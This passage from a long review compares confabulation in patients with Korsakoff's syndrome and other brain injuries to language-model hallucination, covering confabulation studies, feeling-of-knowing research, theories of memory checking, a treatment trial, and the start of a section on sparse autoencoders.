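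Some patients who declined to explain the invented items confabulated freely about other things. One woman gave 15 confabulated answers on an earlier questionnaire by Dalla Barba, which covers similar topics to the battery, but explained only one of the invented items. Patients who acted on their confabulations did not answer significantly more of the questions about invented items than the others did.

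Even so, Nahum and colleagues list a tendency to fill gaps among the causes of confabulation in conversation. Their evidence is that patients who explained more invented items also confabulated more on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 15 patients who took both tests. But the correlation depends heavily on the man who claimed to be a spy, who scored highest on both. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the patients' individual scores is about 0.30, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in 14 patients.

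These tests don't measure embarrassment directly, so a wish to hide forgetfulness may still explain some confabulations. But it doesn't explain well why the man tried to arrange a funeral for his living wife and daughter. Dalla Barba and La Corte accept that wishful thinking shapes some patients' stories, but point out that other stories are dark.

The invented names are also only a partial guide to mid-frequency entities, because patients have never met them before. A question about Marilyn Monroe's father is a closer match, since the name is familiar and only the fact is missing. The evidence on such questions is thinner and less consistent. Nahum and colleagues did not analyse confabulated answers to "don't know" questions separately because they were "extremely rare". By contrast, the patients in the 2016 study, all severe confabulators, often admitted ignorance on these questions but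 still confabulated more on them than on questions about word meanings, orientation or the public future.

### Patients who answer anyway

Kopelman gave an English version of the battery to two patients who confabulated persistently. One was C. The other, AB, was a woman with the signs of Korsakoff's syndrome who also had cancer, which probably made her confabulation worse. For comparison he used two patients whom he classed as non-confabulating, D with damage to the temporal lobes and E with damage to the frontal lobes, and two controls of similar age. Higher scores mean more confabulation:

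| Domain | C | AB | D | E | Controls (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts | 7 | 4.8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Personal events | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orientation | 9 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| "Don't know", general | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| "Don't know", personal | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

The scores can't be simple counts out of 15, because AB scored 15.3 for personal events. They are therefore better for comparing people than for working out how often someone confabulated.

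C and AB both scored well above the controls on the personal "don't know" questions, which fits the gap-filling view. In answer to one, C said that he had been working as an aircraft technician the previous year, a job he had actually done 30 years earlier. But E, whom Kopelman did not class as a confabulator, had the same score as C.

The pattern reverses on the general "don't know" questions, where C scored 1, half the controls' average. His answer about Marilyn Monroe's father is therefore no evidence that he invented facts more readily than a healthy person. The comparison is weak, since there were only two controls and their scores look high. The 13 healthy people in the 2016 study hardly confabulated at all, so Kopelman's scoring may have counted ordinary wrong guesses as confabulations. Either way, C's answer about Monroe's father is a poor model for how Korsakoff's syndrome affects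 factual memory.

A man known as LM is the clearest exception to the rule that patients admit ignorance. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba and Decaix, 2009) reports that he consistently confabulated answers to personal questions like the one in its title. He was 68 and had developed Korsakoff's syndrome after more than 30 years of heavy drinking, according to Medical Xpress' *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (2009). He said that he had spent March 13, 1985 in the Senart Forest, where he often used to go with his family, and that he had worn shorts and a T-shirt on the first day of summer in 1979.

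Dalla Barba and Decaix call this "confabulatory hypermnesia", or excessive memory. They could not trace it to any other mental impairment or an unusual pattern of brain damage. Boing Boing's *Rare form of amnesia involves inventing continuous stream of fictitious events* (2009) adds that LM's short-term memory was normal and his brain showed only mild, diffuse degeneration. The researchers suggest that his sense of his own past had expanded beyond the usual limits of time and detail, which describes what he did more than it explains it.

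Medical Xpress calls patient LM the first reported case, but Kopelman's group had described patient AB in 1997. AB's score on the personal "don't know" questions was nearly four times the controls' average. LM's case may be the extreme end of a range rather than a separate disorder.

These patients are counterexamples to a strong version of Dalla Barba and La Corte's claim, that confabulators always admit ignorance when healthy people would. They give the gap-filling view little support, since a few patients answering such questions doesn't show that patients in general fill every gap. C, AB and LM all gave their unusual answers to questions about their own past, possibly because a question about a day in 1985 can bring to mind many real outings, any of which might seem right, whereas "Bleumont" brings nothing to mind.

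### What confabulations are made of

Studies of what patients say support this explanation. In *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia*, La Corte, Dalla Barba and colleagues (2010) used the Confabulation Battery to collect 424 confabulations from 18 patients. "Habit confabulations", in which a patient mistakes a habit, a repeated event or over-learned information for a single event, made up 42% of confabulations in the ten patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 62% in the eight whose amnesia had other causes.

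Hospital patients who confabulate about the previous day, for example, often say that they went to work or had dinner at home as usual, describing a real routine that they did not follow that day. LM's trip to the Senart Forest fits this pattern, and an answer quoted in the blog post *confabulatory hypermnesia* (2009) fits it more loosely. When asked about the most important advances in space exploration in the next ten years, LM said that people would land on the Moon, moving one of the most famous events of the twentieth century into the future.

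Mara Serra and colleagues tested the idea directly in a 2014 experiment described by Dalla Barba and La Corte. Patients studied some items once and others four times. Those who confabulated tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, while patients with amnesia who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. Patients who made the mistake more often also produced more habit confabulations on the battery.

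In the 2016 study, habits made up only 37% of confabulations at the first test. Another 19% were true events that the patient had put in the wrong time or place, and 18% were confusions with related events or between family members. A further 18% were plausible stories that the raters couldn't link to the patient's life or to public events. This last group may include some habits that the raters didn't know about, but it may also include real inventions, like the friend MG claimed to have brought to the hospital.

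Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy somewhat resembles the more common types of confabulation. Because the paper it named is real, a rater using this scheme would probably classify the answer as a confusion with related material. It would not be a habit confabulation in the usual sense, which requires someone to mistake a routine for an episode in their own life.

### Does the same false answer return?

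Dalla Barba and colleagues gave their 13 patients the whole battery twice, on average about a year apart. When a question had drawn a confabulation the first time, patients confabulated again 44.7% of the time, and 72.9% of these later confabulations were consistent with the earlier ones. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about a third of the original confabulations returned in a similar form.

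The study counts a patient's answers as consistent if they are the same type of confabulation in response to the same question, even if their content differs. A patient who says once that he went to work yesterday, and another time that he had dinner at home as usual, has produced two habit confabulations, so his answers could count as consistent. Dalla Barba and colleagues conclude that patients tend to give the same response each time, but this measure cannot show that.

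The figures are still higher than chance would produce. The patients gave 396 confabulations in 2,145 answers at the second test, so if these had fallen at random, only about 18% of the original confabulations would have recurred on the same question. But confabulations cluster, because most patients confabulate far more about personal events than about word meanings. Someone who confabulates on a random 60% of the questions about personal events each time will appear to repeat 60% of those confabulations. Some of the persistence therefore reflects which questions are hard rather than lasting false memories.

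The match in type is harder to explain by chance. Given how common each type was, only about a quarter of the repeated confabulations should have matched by chance. The question will also have influenced the type, so the fair baseline is somewhat higher, but probably not as high as the observed 73%.

Patients evidently vary in whether they keep confabulating. CA, the woman with the sore throat, confabulated again on 91% of questions in an earlier study, and 78% of those answers were consistent. But seven of the eight patients Armin Schnider and colleagues followed eventually stopped, and Kopelman writes that spontaneous confabulation usually fades between nine months and three years after it begins. The group in the 2016 study gave 16% fewer confabulations at the second test. The fall was not statistically significant, but a study of 13 people could easily miss a moderate recovery.

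Patients' confabulations are therefore partly stable. This fits neither of computer scientists' technical definitions of "confabulation", because one requires the answer to vary and the other requires it to stay the same. Retesting a patient after a year is also very different from rerunning a prompt a moment later, because the patient may have recovered or moved home in the meantime, while the model's weights stay the same.

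### Personal memories and general knowledge

Patients confabulate mainly about personal events, whereas the questions that expose language models' hallucinations about entities concern public facts. In *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* (2008), 42 patients confabulated most about their own lives. Nahum and colleagues' 19 patients averaged 6.1 confabulations in the personal part of a questionnaire and 0.8 in the general part, where only five patients confabulated at all.

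The two kinds of error also seem fairly independent. In *Screening for confabulations with the confabulation screen*, Dalla Barba (2020) reports on 30 confabulating patients who took the full battery and a short test of ten questions about personal events. Patients who confabulated more on the short test also confabulated more about the present and their plans, but not about impersonal matters. Nahum and colleagues, however, found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between the personal and general parts of their questionnaire. The man who claimed to be a spy probably accounts for some of it, because he gave about a third of all the general confabulations.

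Many confabulators also keep much of their general knowledge. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that these patients can usually say what happened to Princess Diana or who is president of the United States. C did not confabulate more than the controls about general knowledge, although he placed several politicians in the wrong decade. AB, however, did confabulate more than the controls about general knowledge.

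"Spared" is a generous description of these results, because the public questions in the battery concern very famous people and events, such as the French Revolution. They resemble the popular questions that language models usually get right. A patient could answer all of them correctly and still be wrong about a minor politician. None of these studies tested patients on entities ranging from famous to obscure, so the results can't show whether patients' false statements about public facts are most common for entities they know only slightly.

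### The claim of a formal parallel

Despite these differences, Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, claims that the parallel between hallucination and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome is "formal" and "not metaphorical". Borrill's wider subject is computer systems that commit to each step without checking whether the result makes sense, such as file-sharing services that silently overwrite a document. Borrill argues that a language model commits to each token in the same way, and that a patient's brain fills gaps in memory with a story it never checks against what happened.

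A table in the paper compares confabulation with language model hallucination. It describes confabulation as "schema-driven gap filling" whose root cause is hippocampal damage, which stops patients from storing new memories. For the language model, it lists the root cause as an architecture with no step for reflection. According to the table, the patient's belief in the false memory corresponds to the fluency of the model's text, and in both cases someone else has to find the error.

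Clinical evidence suggests that damage to the hippocampus does not cause confabulation, even though this structure deep in the temporal lobe is essential for remembering new events. Gilboa and Moscovitch reviewed 79 cases of confabulation in 2002 and found none with damage to the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte add another 28 patients whose hippocampus was normal. They report that patients who have lost the hippocampus completely on both sides have severe amnesia but do not confabulate. In Korsakoff's syndrome, Borrill's example, the classic damage is to the mammillary bodies and the thalamus.

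People with partial damage to the hippocampus can confabulate. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and some people with the disease confabulate. One of Nahum and colleagues' patients had damage from encephalitis in the inner temporal lobes on both sides, and she confabulated and acted on her false beliefs. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that some of the hippocampus survives in such cases. This reply risks excusing any exception, because complete destruction on both sides is rare. But they do say that good evidence of confabulation in patients with complete destruction would prove them wrong. The nearest case is a patient from 1973 who confabulated and had extensive damage to the region around the hippocampus, but the report does not document the state of the hippocampus itself.

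Their further claim that the hippocampus generates confabulations is more speculative, and Borrill's table is correct only if that claim is true. If hippocampal damage caused confabulation, patients who had lost the whole hippocampus should confabulate the most. *Diencephalic versus Hippocampal Amnesia in Alzheimer's Disease* supports the same view within a single disease. It proposes that 17 patients who confabulated had a different form of Alzheimer's from 30 patients with the classic memory loss.

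Borrill could attribute confabulation to a failure to check retrieved memories, as several theories do, rather than to the hippocampus. That would make the two root causes more alike, but the parallel would still not be formal. In mathematics, a formal equivalence pairs the parts of one system with the parts of another and shows that the pairs behave in the same way. Borrill's table lists resemblances in words, some of them loose. For instance, it matches fluency, a property of text, with belief, a state of a person, although people can speak fluently about things they don't believe.

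The account also predicts more confabulation than patients show. If their brains filled every gap unchecked, patients would have explained who Princess Lolita was, but most did not. Similarly, writing one token at a time can't be enough to cause a hallucination, because a model writes its correct answers the same way.

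## How do people sense that they know something, and how does that sense fail?

People can often tell at once that they don't know a name, as most of Nahum and colleagues' patients seemed to do with "Princess Lolita". It is harder for people to tell that they don't know a particular fact about someone familiar, such as Marilyn Monroe's father's job. The feeling of knowing helps people decide whether to search for an answer, and the feeling of rightness helps them decide whether to trust the one they find.

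Experiments suggest that the feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind, not on detecting the answer in memory. The feeling is therefore usually fairly accurate, but it misleads when a familiar name brings up plausible wrong answers. Much less is certain about the feeling of rightness. Most of the evidence comes from patients who confabulate, and researchers disagree about what has gone wrong in them.

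### Hart's test

In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) introduced the standard test. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they can't answer, they judge whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then choose from several options, such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. This last step works because recognition is usually more sensitive than recall, so it can pick up memories that people fail to produce unaided (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984).

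Hart ran the test on groups of 22 and 16 people and found that their feelings predicted fairly well which answers they would recognise. Later studies mostly agreed, although Koriat (1993) describes the typical accuracy as above chance but far from perfect. Hart explained this accuracy by proposing that the mind has a monitor that can detect a stored answer even when the person can't retrieve it.

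The accuracy of the feeling is weak evidence for such a monitor. Someone who has never followed cricket can correctly predict that they won't recognise the name of England's wicketkeeper in 1962. They can infer this from being aware that they know nothing about cricket, without checking whether the name is in memory. To test Hart's explanation, researchers had to change the feeling without changing what people knew, or the reverse.

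### Familiarity with the question

In Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter's *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), participants saw an arithmetic problem and had to decide very quickly whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. After seeing 25 + 39 many times, they were more likely to say that they knew the answer to 25 × 39, which they had never seen. Practice had made the numbers familiar but had not taught them the new answer. If the feeling of knowing came from detecting a stored answer, practice on the first problem should not have affected it.

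Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, also found that the feeling of knowing can change separately from recall. They used pairs of words in which the first word cued the second. Rating the cue for pleasantness beforehand strengthened participants' feeling of knowing without improving their recall. Producing the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved their recall but didn't strengthen the feeling. A third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, was less clear because showing people the answer in advance also strengthened the feeling.

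Familiarity also affects how people decide that they don't know something. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes experiments that made questions more familiar to people who did not know the answers. The added familiarity made them slower to say "don't know" and more likely to claim, wrongly, that they did know. People therefore seem to admit ignorance faster when a question is unfamiliar.

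### How much comes to mind

Asher Koriat proposed instead that the feeling of knowing comes from the fragments that often come to mind when people search for an answer and fail, such as a first letter or a related name. On his account, the feeling is stronger when more fragments come to mind and when they come more easily. People can't tell directly whether these fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling as much as right ones.

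Koriat tested this by asking people to memorise nonsense strings of letters, recall as many letters as they could, and judge whether they would recognise the whole string. Their feeling of knowing grew with the number of letters they recalled, including incorrect ones. This feeling still predicted recognition fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement in rank order. The number of letters recalled, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well, at 0.58.

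A feeling that doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct can be this accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct. Koriat (1995) concludes that people "have no direct knowledge of their own knowledge", and that they judge their memories well only when the memories are good. The feeling should therefore fail on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind.

One such question was which US state Yale University is in. None of the Israeli participants who tried it gave the right answer (Connecticut), but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right state, but only 8% recognised it. When another group got the same question about the College of William and Mary, nobody named a state, and people correctly felt that they did not know.

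The questions about Yale and William and Mary have the same set of possible answers, the US states. Koriat and Levy-Sadot think the difference is that Yale was a familiar name and William and Mary was not. Yale was familiar enough to start a search, and the search produced wrong answers. For these participants, Yale was much like a mid-frequency entity.

### Familiarity first, then search

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two accounts into a sequence. The name's familiarity quickly produces an initial feeling of knowing, and if that feeling is strong enough, the person searches memory. Whatever the search brings up strengthens the feeling. If the name is unfamiliar, the person hardly searches, so the number of possible answers should make little difference to that feeling.

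They tested this with sets of four questions. In one set, they asked who composed and who choreographed the ballet *Swan Lake*, then asked the same about *The Legend of Joseph*, a much less familiar ballet. People can name many more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions should bring more candidates to mind. Koriat's account predicts that this will strengthen the feeling of knowing, even though having more candidates should logically make the right one harder to pick.

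Forty students each tried to answer 36 questions and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. The average estimate was 49% for familiar names and 33% for unfamiliar ones. It was 45% for questions with many candidates and 38% for those with few, and most of this difference came from the questions about familiar names. In a second experiment, the same pattern appeared when students judged after a delay, but not when they judged immediately. This fits the proposed sequence, because an immediate judgement leaves no time for a search.

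The stronger feeling might also partly reflect real knowledge, because the questions were not equally hard. In a preliminary study, people correctly answered about 11% of the questions with many candidates but only 3–5% of those with few. However, real knowledge can't easily explain why the difference in feeling was larger for familiar names, since the difference in correct answers was larger for unfamiliar ones.

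Having an answer, even a wrong one, made people more optimistic about recognising the right one. Students put their chance at 77% on average when they had written an answer, compared with 37% when they had written nothing. Only a quarter of the written answers were correct.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

People often claim to know something about invented names, which they shouldn't do if unfamiliar names stop the search. Psychologists call this overclaiming. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed a questionnaire in which respondents rate their familiarity with a long list of people, works and ideas, about a fifth of which do not exist. Someone who claims to know everything on it gets no credit for knowledge, because the score depends on telling the real items from the invented ones.

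In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then about particular financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more knowledgeable people considered themselves about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the made-up terms. In another experiment, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz, which made them feel expert, claimed to know more about nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard quiz.

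These results suggest that people partly infer what they know from what they think someone like them should know. The invented terms may also seem familiar because they consist of familiar words, just as 25 × 39 seemed familiar after practice with 25 + 39. Some people may claim to know the terms only to look well informed, but that would not easily explain the effect of the quiz.

A difference in tasks can explain why healthy people claim to know "annualized credit" when most of Nahum and colleagues' patients declined to explain Princess Lolita. Ticking a box for slight familiarity is easy, but the patients had to say who the princess was, and a vague sense of having heard the name doesn't provide an answer.

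### Familiar events with missing details

A study of news stories shows more directly what happens when people recognise a subject but lack a fact about it. In *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, Umanath, Coane and colleagues (2023) asked 148 younger and older adults about 87 events from 2006 to 2016. Participants first rated each event's familiarity from 1 to 5. They then answered a question about a detail, such as how Saddam Hussein was executed, and could reply "I don't know" or "I don't remember". Finally, they answered the same questions with four options to choose from, so a pure guess would be right 25% of the time.

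| First response | Earlier familiarity rating | Later chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.66 | 94% |
| "I don't remember" | 3.16 | 62% |
| Wrong answer | 3.19 | 43% |
| "I don't know" | 1.84 | 42% |

People mostly said "I don't know" about unfamiliar events and "I don't remember" about familiar ones, although nobody had told them how to use the two responses. They were right to distinguish them, since they later recognised many more of the answers they said they didn't remember than of those they said they didn't know.

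Wrong answers don't fit this pattern. When people answered wrongly, the events seemed just as familiar as the ones they said they couldn't remember, but people later recognised the right answer no more often than when they had said "I don't know". Familiarity therefore helped to show whether people would think an answer worth looking for, but not whether they had forgotten a detail or were about to get it wrong.

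The 43% may understate what people had stored. Someone who first wrote that Eric Garner was shot would later see "shot" among the options and might choose it again out of consistency. The study also used events chosen to be moderately familiar, so it can't show whether wrong answers are rarer for very famous events.

### Patients who misjudge what they know

If the feeling of knowing depends on familiarity and on what comes to mind, someone could have a very poor memory and still judge it accurately. In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire checked this by giving a version of Hart's test to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients with amnesia from other causes and people with normal memories. The patients with other kinds of amnesia predicted what they would recognise about as well as the controls did. The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome predicted it poorly, which suggests that their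 problem was more than a loss of memory.

Damage to the frontal lobes is a plausible explanation, since Korsakoff's syndrome often affects their function. In 1989 Jeri Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire tested patients who had frontal damage but not amnesia. Their feeling of knowing was inaccurate for sentences they had learned one to three days earlier but normal for general knowledge, so frontal damage alone did not reproduce the whole problem in Korsakoff's syndrome. A later review, *Metamemory experiments in neurological populations*, found a strong correlation between how well the frontal lobes work and how accurately people judge their memories.

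These results don't explain confabulation by themselves. In Hart's test, people predict whether they will recognise an answer they have failed to recall, whereas a confabulating patient has already given an answer and believes it. A patient could be bad at predicting what they will recognise and still say "I don't know" whenever nothing comes to mind. To explain why a false answer seems true, researchers have to look at what happens after retrieval.

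### How a false memory comes to feel right

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues in Toronto explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval, the processes that search memory and check the results. Kopelman's patient C, who dated a job from 30 years earlier to the previous year, can illustrate these steps.

The question first acts as a cue that automatically activates memories linked to it. A question about work, for example, is likely to bring up a job held for years. This step depends on the hippocampus and nearby areas. If nothing suitable comes up, the person searches deliberately, perhaps by thinking about where they were living at the time. The search depends on the frontal lobes.

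The first check happens before the person has thought about the memory. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, helps produce a feeling that the memory does or does not fit the question. A healthy man asked about last year might remember his old job but immediately sense that it is the wrong answer. He can then check more slowly and deliberately by comparing the memory with other things he knows, such as how long ago he retired. This second check relies more on the outer parts of the frontal lobes.

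Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, note that on this account either check can fail. The two failures may be connected. People tend to use the slow check when they are uncertain or when two memories compete. If ventromedial damage makes the old job feel right, the patient has no reason to doubt it and may never start the slow check, even if he can still do it.

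This account explains why amnesia alone does not cause confabulation, and why patients are so sure of what they say. It also predicts that patients will confabulate about public facts as well as their own lives if the question requires enough searching. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo tested this in 1997 by asking patients to describe personal and historical events related to cue words. Confabulating patients produced false accounts of both. This may help explain why such patients do well on many questions about public knowledge, such as who is president, that don't require the kind of search needed to come up with a historical event involving a ship.

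Other evidence supports the distinction between stored memories and the search for them. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study in which researchers recorded sixteen events in patients' lives and later asked the patients about them. Patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, recalled fewer events than healthy people and gave much less detail. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled only slightly fewer events than healthy people and described those they recalled just as fully. But only one of the prefrontal patients had damage limited to the ventromedial area, and the researchers did not measure whether the memories felt right.

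Researchers often infer that a patient has a strong feeling of rightness because the patient insists on a false memory, then use that feeling to explain the insistence. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would need to measure the feeling separately and show that it goes wrong before the patient states the answer.

### Rival explanations

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm burst. She believed she worked there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. Schnider argues that the brain normally filters out memories that have nothing to do with the present, and that this filter has failed in patients who, like her, act on their false beliefs.

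To test the filter, Schnider and colleagues show people a long series of pictures and ask them to point out any that repeat. They then show the same pictures in a new order and ask only about repeats within the second series. Familiarity is enough for the first part but not the second, because by then every picture is familiar. Healthy people find both parts easy. Patients with ordinary amnesia do about as well on one part as on the other. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more mistakes in the second part, mostly by saying that a picture has already appeared in that series when it has not. Their performance recovers as their confusion clears.

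Recordings from healthy people suggest that the filter works very quickly. Their brain activity distinguishes the crucial pictures after 200–300 milliseconds, before signs of recognition appear at 400–600 milliseconds. Schnider links this process to extinction, the ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. The psychiatrist kept expecting patients even though she never found any waiting for her.

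Schnider reports that every known patient of this kind with a clearly limited injury had damage to the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or to areas directly connected with it. All 20 patients in Triviño and colleagues' trial acted on their confabulations, but the scans of some showed bleeding mainly in the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. These cases suggest that the anatomical rule is less strict than it sounds, but they do not refute it, because the scans may have missed smaller injuries elsewhere and "directly connected" covers a lot of the brain.

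The filter explains well why someone gets up to go to a job they left years ago, but it explains little about a false answer to a question about Marilyn Monroe's father. That error has nothing to do with whether a memory belongs to the present.

Some researchers think wishful thinking shapes confabulations, because the false memories they collected from patients were more pleasant than the truth. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gave 19 healthy people Schnider's task with pleasant and neutral pictures. The brain signal associated with the filter was equally strong for both. Pleasantness evidently did not weaken the filter in these people, but wishes could still affect which memories patients retrieve in the first place.

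According to the source-monitoring account, patients confuse where their memories came from, for instance by mistaking something they imagined for something that happened. In Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008), *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, 16 healthy volunteers saw clues such as "A farm animal: C". They either read the answer, in this case "cow", or had to imagine it, and later tried to remember which they had done. Lower activity in an area at the base of the frontal lobes was associated with mistaking imagined words for ones they had seen.

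Schnider objects to the idea that source confusion is the main problem in confabulation, because tests of source memory do not predict which patients will act on false beliefs, require conscious effort, and rely on a different part of the frontal lobes. Source confusion might still explain particular confabulations, such as when a patient remembers a conversation about an event as the event itself.

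Dalla Barba argues that confabulating patients keep a sense of personal time, in that they can still think of themselves as having a past, a present and a future, but can't reach the memories of particular days. They use habits and well-learned facts instead, and experience these as single events. This predicts that errors about the past, the present date and future plans should occur together while knowledge of words and public facts survives, which is roughly what most studies with the Confabulation Battery found. The account also explains why so many confabulations are habits. Dalla Barba's main objection to the checking theories is that a general failure to check memories should produce false answers of every kind.

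Moscovitch and Melo's patients confabulated about historical events that no one could have experienced, and AB confabulated about general knowledge. Both findings are a problem for Dalla Barba's account. Schnider also disputes Dalla Barba and La Corte's claim about the hippocampus, saying that even very extensive damage to it does not prevent confabulation.

These theories may partly describe different patients. The strategic retrieval theory is the most useful for explaining false answers about a familiar public figure because it applies to any retrieved fact, while Schnider's and Dalla Barba's theories are mainly about people's place in time. But the strategic retrieval theory's central claim, that a faulty feeling of rightness comes first, has less direct support than Schnider's finding that confused patients fail one specific task.

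### Familiarity without false belief

Déjà vu shows that a misleading feeling of familiarity does not have to produce a false belief. People who feel that they have been in a new place before usually know that they have not. Gerrans (2014) notes in *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* that this is generally true even of persistent déjà vu. Some people with temporal lobe epilepsy find everything strangely familiar for long periods, but they do not normally conclude that they have lived through it all before.

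A few patients do reach that conclusion. In a condition called recollective confabulation, a person has something like déjà vu about a new event and then describes an earlier occasion when it supposedly happened. Chris Moulin, who studied such patients, found that their recall of real events was relatively intact. Moulin suggests that familiarity normally starts a search for details, and that these patients use their memory to justify a false sense of familiarity.

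Gerrans argues that the difference is whether people can reject the thought the feeling suggests. This ability seems to depend on the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. Some patients with damage both there and in an area that recognises faces form false beliefs about who they are seeing. In the Fregoli delusion, for example, a stranger seems familiar, and the patient decides it must be someone they know in disguise.

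The strategic retrieval account would treat déjà vu as a false early signal that the slower check corrects. But patients with recollective confabulation may have a stronger feeling than people with déjà vu, or a different one, such as a sense of actually remembering. Researchers call this sense *déjà vécu* ("already lived") and distinguish it from the familiarity of ordinary déjà vu. The comparison does show that familiarity alone is not enough to produce confabulation, but if the feelings differ, it can't show that a failed check makes the difference.

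### Can patients learn to check their memories again?

If some confabulating patients can still check their memories but don't see the need, showing them their mistakes might help. Triviño and colleagues tried this at a hospital in Granada with 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months after a brain injury. Ten had nine sessions of treatment over three weeks, while the other ten waited.

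In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as pictures of objects, news stories or photographs from their own life, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every answer and showed the patient the original material again, so that the patient could not dispute the errors. She also told the patient to pay more attention and think before answering, and that "not answering is better than guessing".

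The researchers tested both groups before and after the three weeks with new material and no feedback. These are the average numbers of each type of response:

| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Confabulations fell by almost three quarters in the treated group and rose slightly in the waiting group. Five patients from the waiting group then had the treatment and also improved. Before treatment, all ten patients in the treated group had acted on their false beliefs, for instance by trying to leave for work. Afterwards only one still did, and only occasionally. All 20 patients had also made Fregoli-type errors, in which they mistook strangers for people they knew. These errors remained in only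 four of the 15 who had treatment.

Triviño and colleagues argue that a brain could not rebuild a destroyed ability in three weeks, so the patients must have kept the slower, deliberate check without using it. Two results fit this idea. Patients were less certain of the few confabulations that remained, and their scores on standard tests of learning and recall did not improve significantly, which suggests that their memories had not simply recovered.

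After treatment, patients left no more questions unanswered than before, even though the therapist had told them to stay silent when unsure. This fits less well with the idea that they had become better at checking their memories. They replaced false answers mostly with correct ones. Better checking could have this effect if rejecting a false memory gave patients a chance to find the true one. But patients may also have learned to study the items more carefully, which would have given them better memories to retrieve. The treatment trained both skills together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from checking.

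The evidence that the benefit extended beyond the exercises is also weaker. In an interview about their lives and general knowledge, the 15 treated patients gave an average of 7.4 confabulations, down from 17.4 before treatment. The researchers did not repeat the interview with patients at the end of the waiting period, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Relatives reported improvements in daily life, but they knew the patients were taking part in a treatment study.

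The trial was small and not randomised. A neuropsychologist assigned the first patients in sequence and later ones by address, so that those from the city waited and those from other towns started treatment at once. The waiting patients had no comparable sessions with a therapist, so attention and practice may explain part of the difference. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from five patients, and the researchers tested only one of them after 18 months. They also excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, which rules out most people with Korsakoff's syndrome. A larger trial could give two groups the same exercises and advice but tell only one group which answers were wrong. If only that group improved, this would be much better evidence that patients can learn to check their memories again.

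## Do language models register whether they recognise an entity?

People judge whether they know something largely by how familiar the question seems. Language models may do something similar. Their activations differ between entities they can recall facts about and entities they can't. By altering those activations, several research teams have made models decline to answer or invent answers.

It is less clear how much a model relies on this difference in ordinary use. Most of the striking effects come from changes far larger than any that occur naturally, and the best-known experiment excluded entities between known and unknown.

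### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the activations for a token are a list of 2,304 numbers. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a single idea. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate and much simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

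Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *a* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises

(squared distance between *x* and the sum) + λ × (number of *a*s that are not zero)

The first part keeps the sum close to the original activations. The second pushes most of the *a*s to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A direction that is active on only a few kinds of text is often easy to interpret as a feature. Researchers turn a feature up by adding more of its direction to the activations.

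### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

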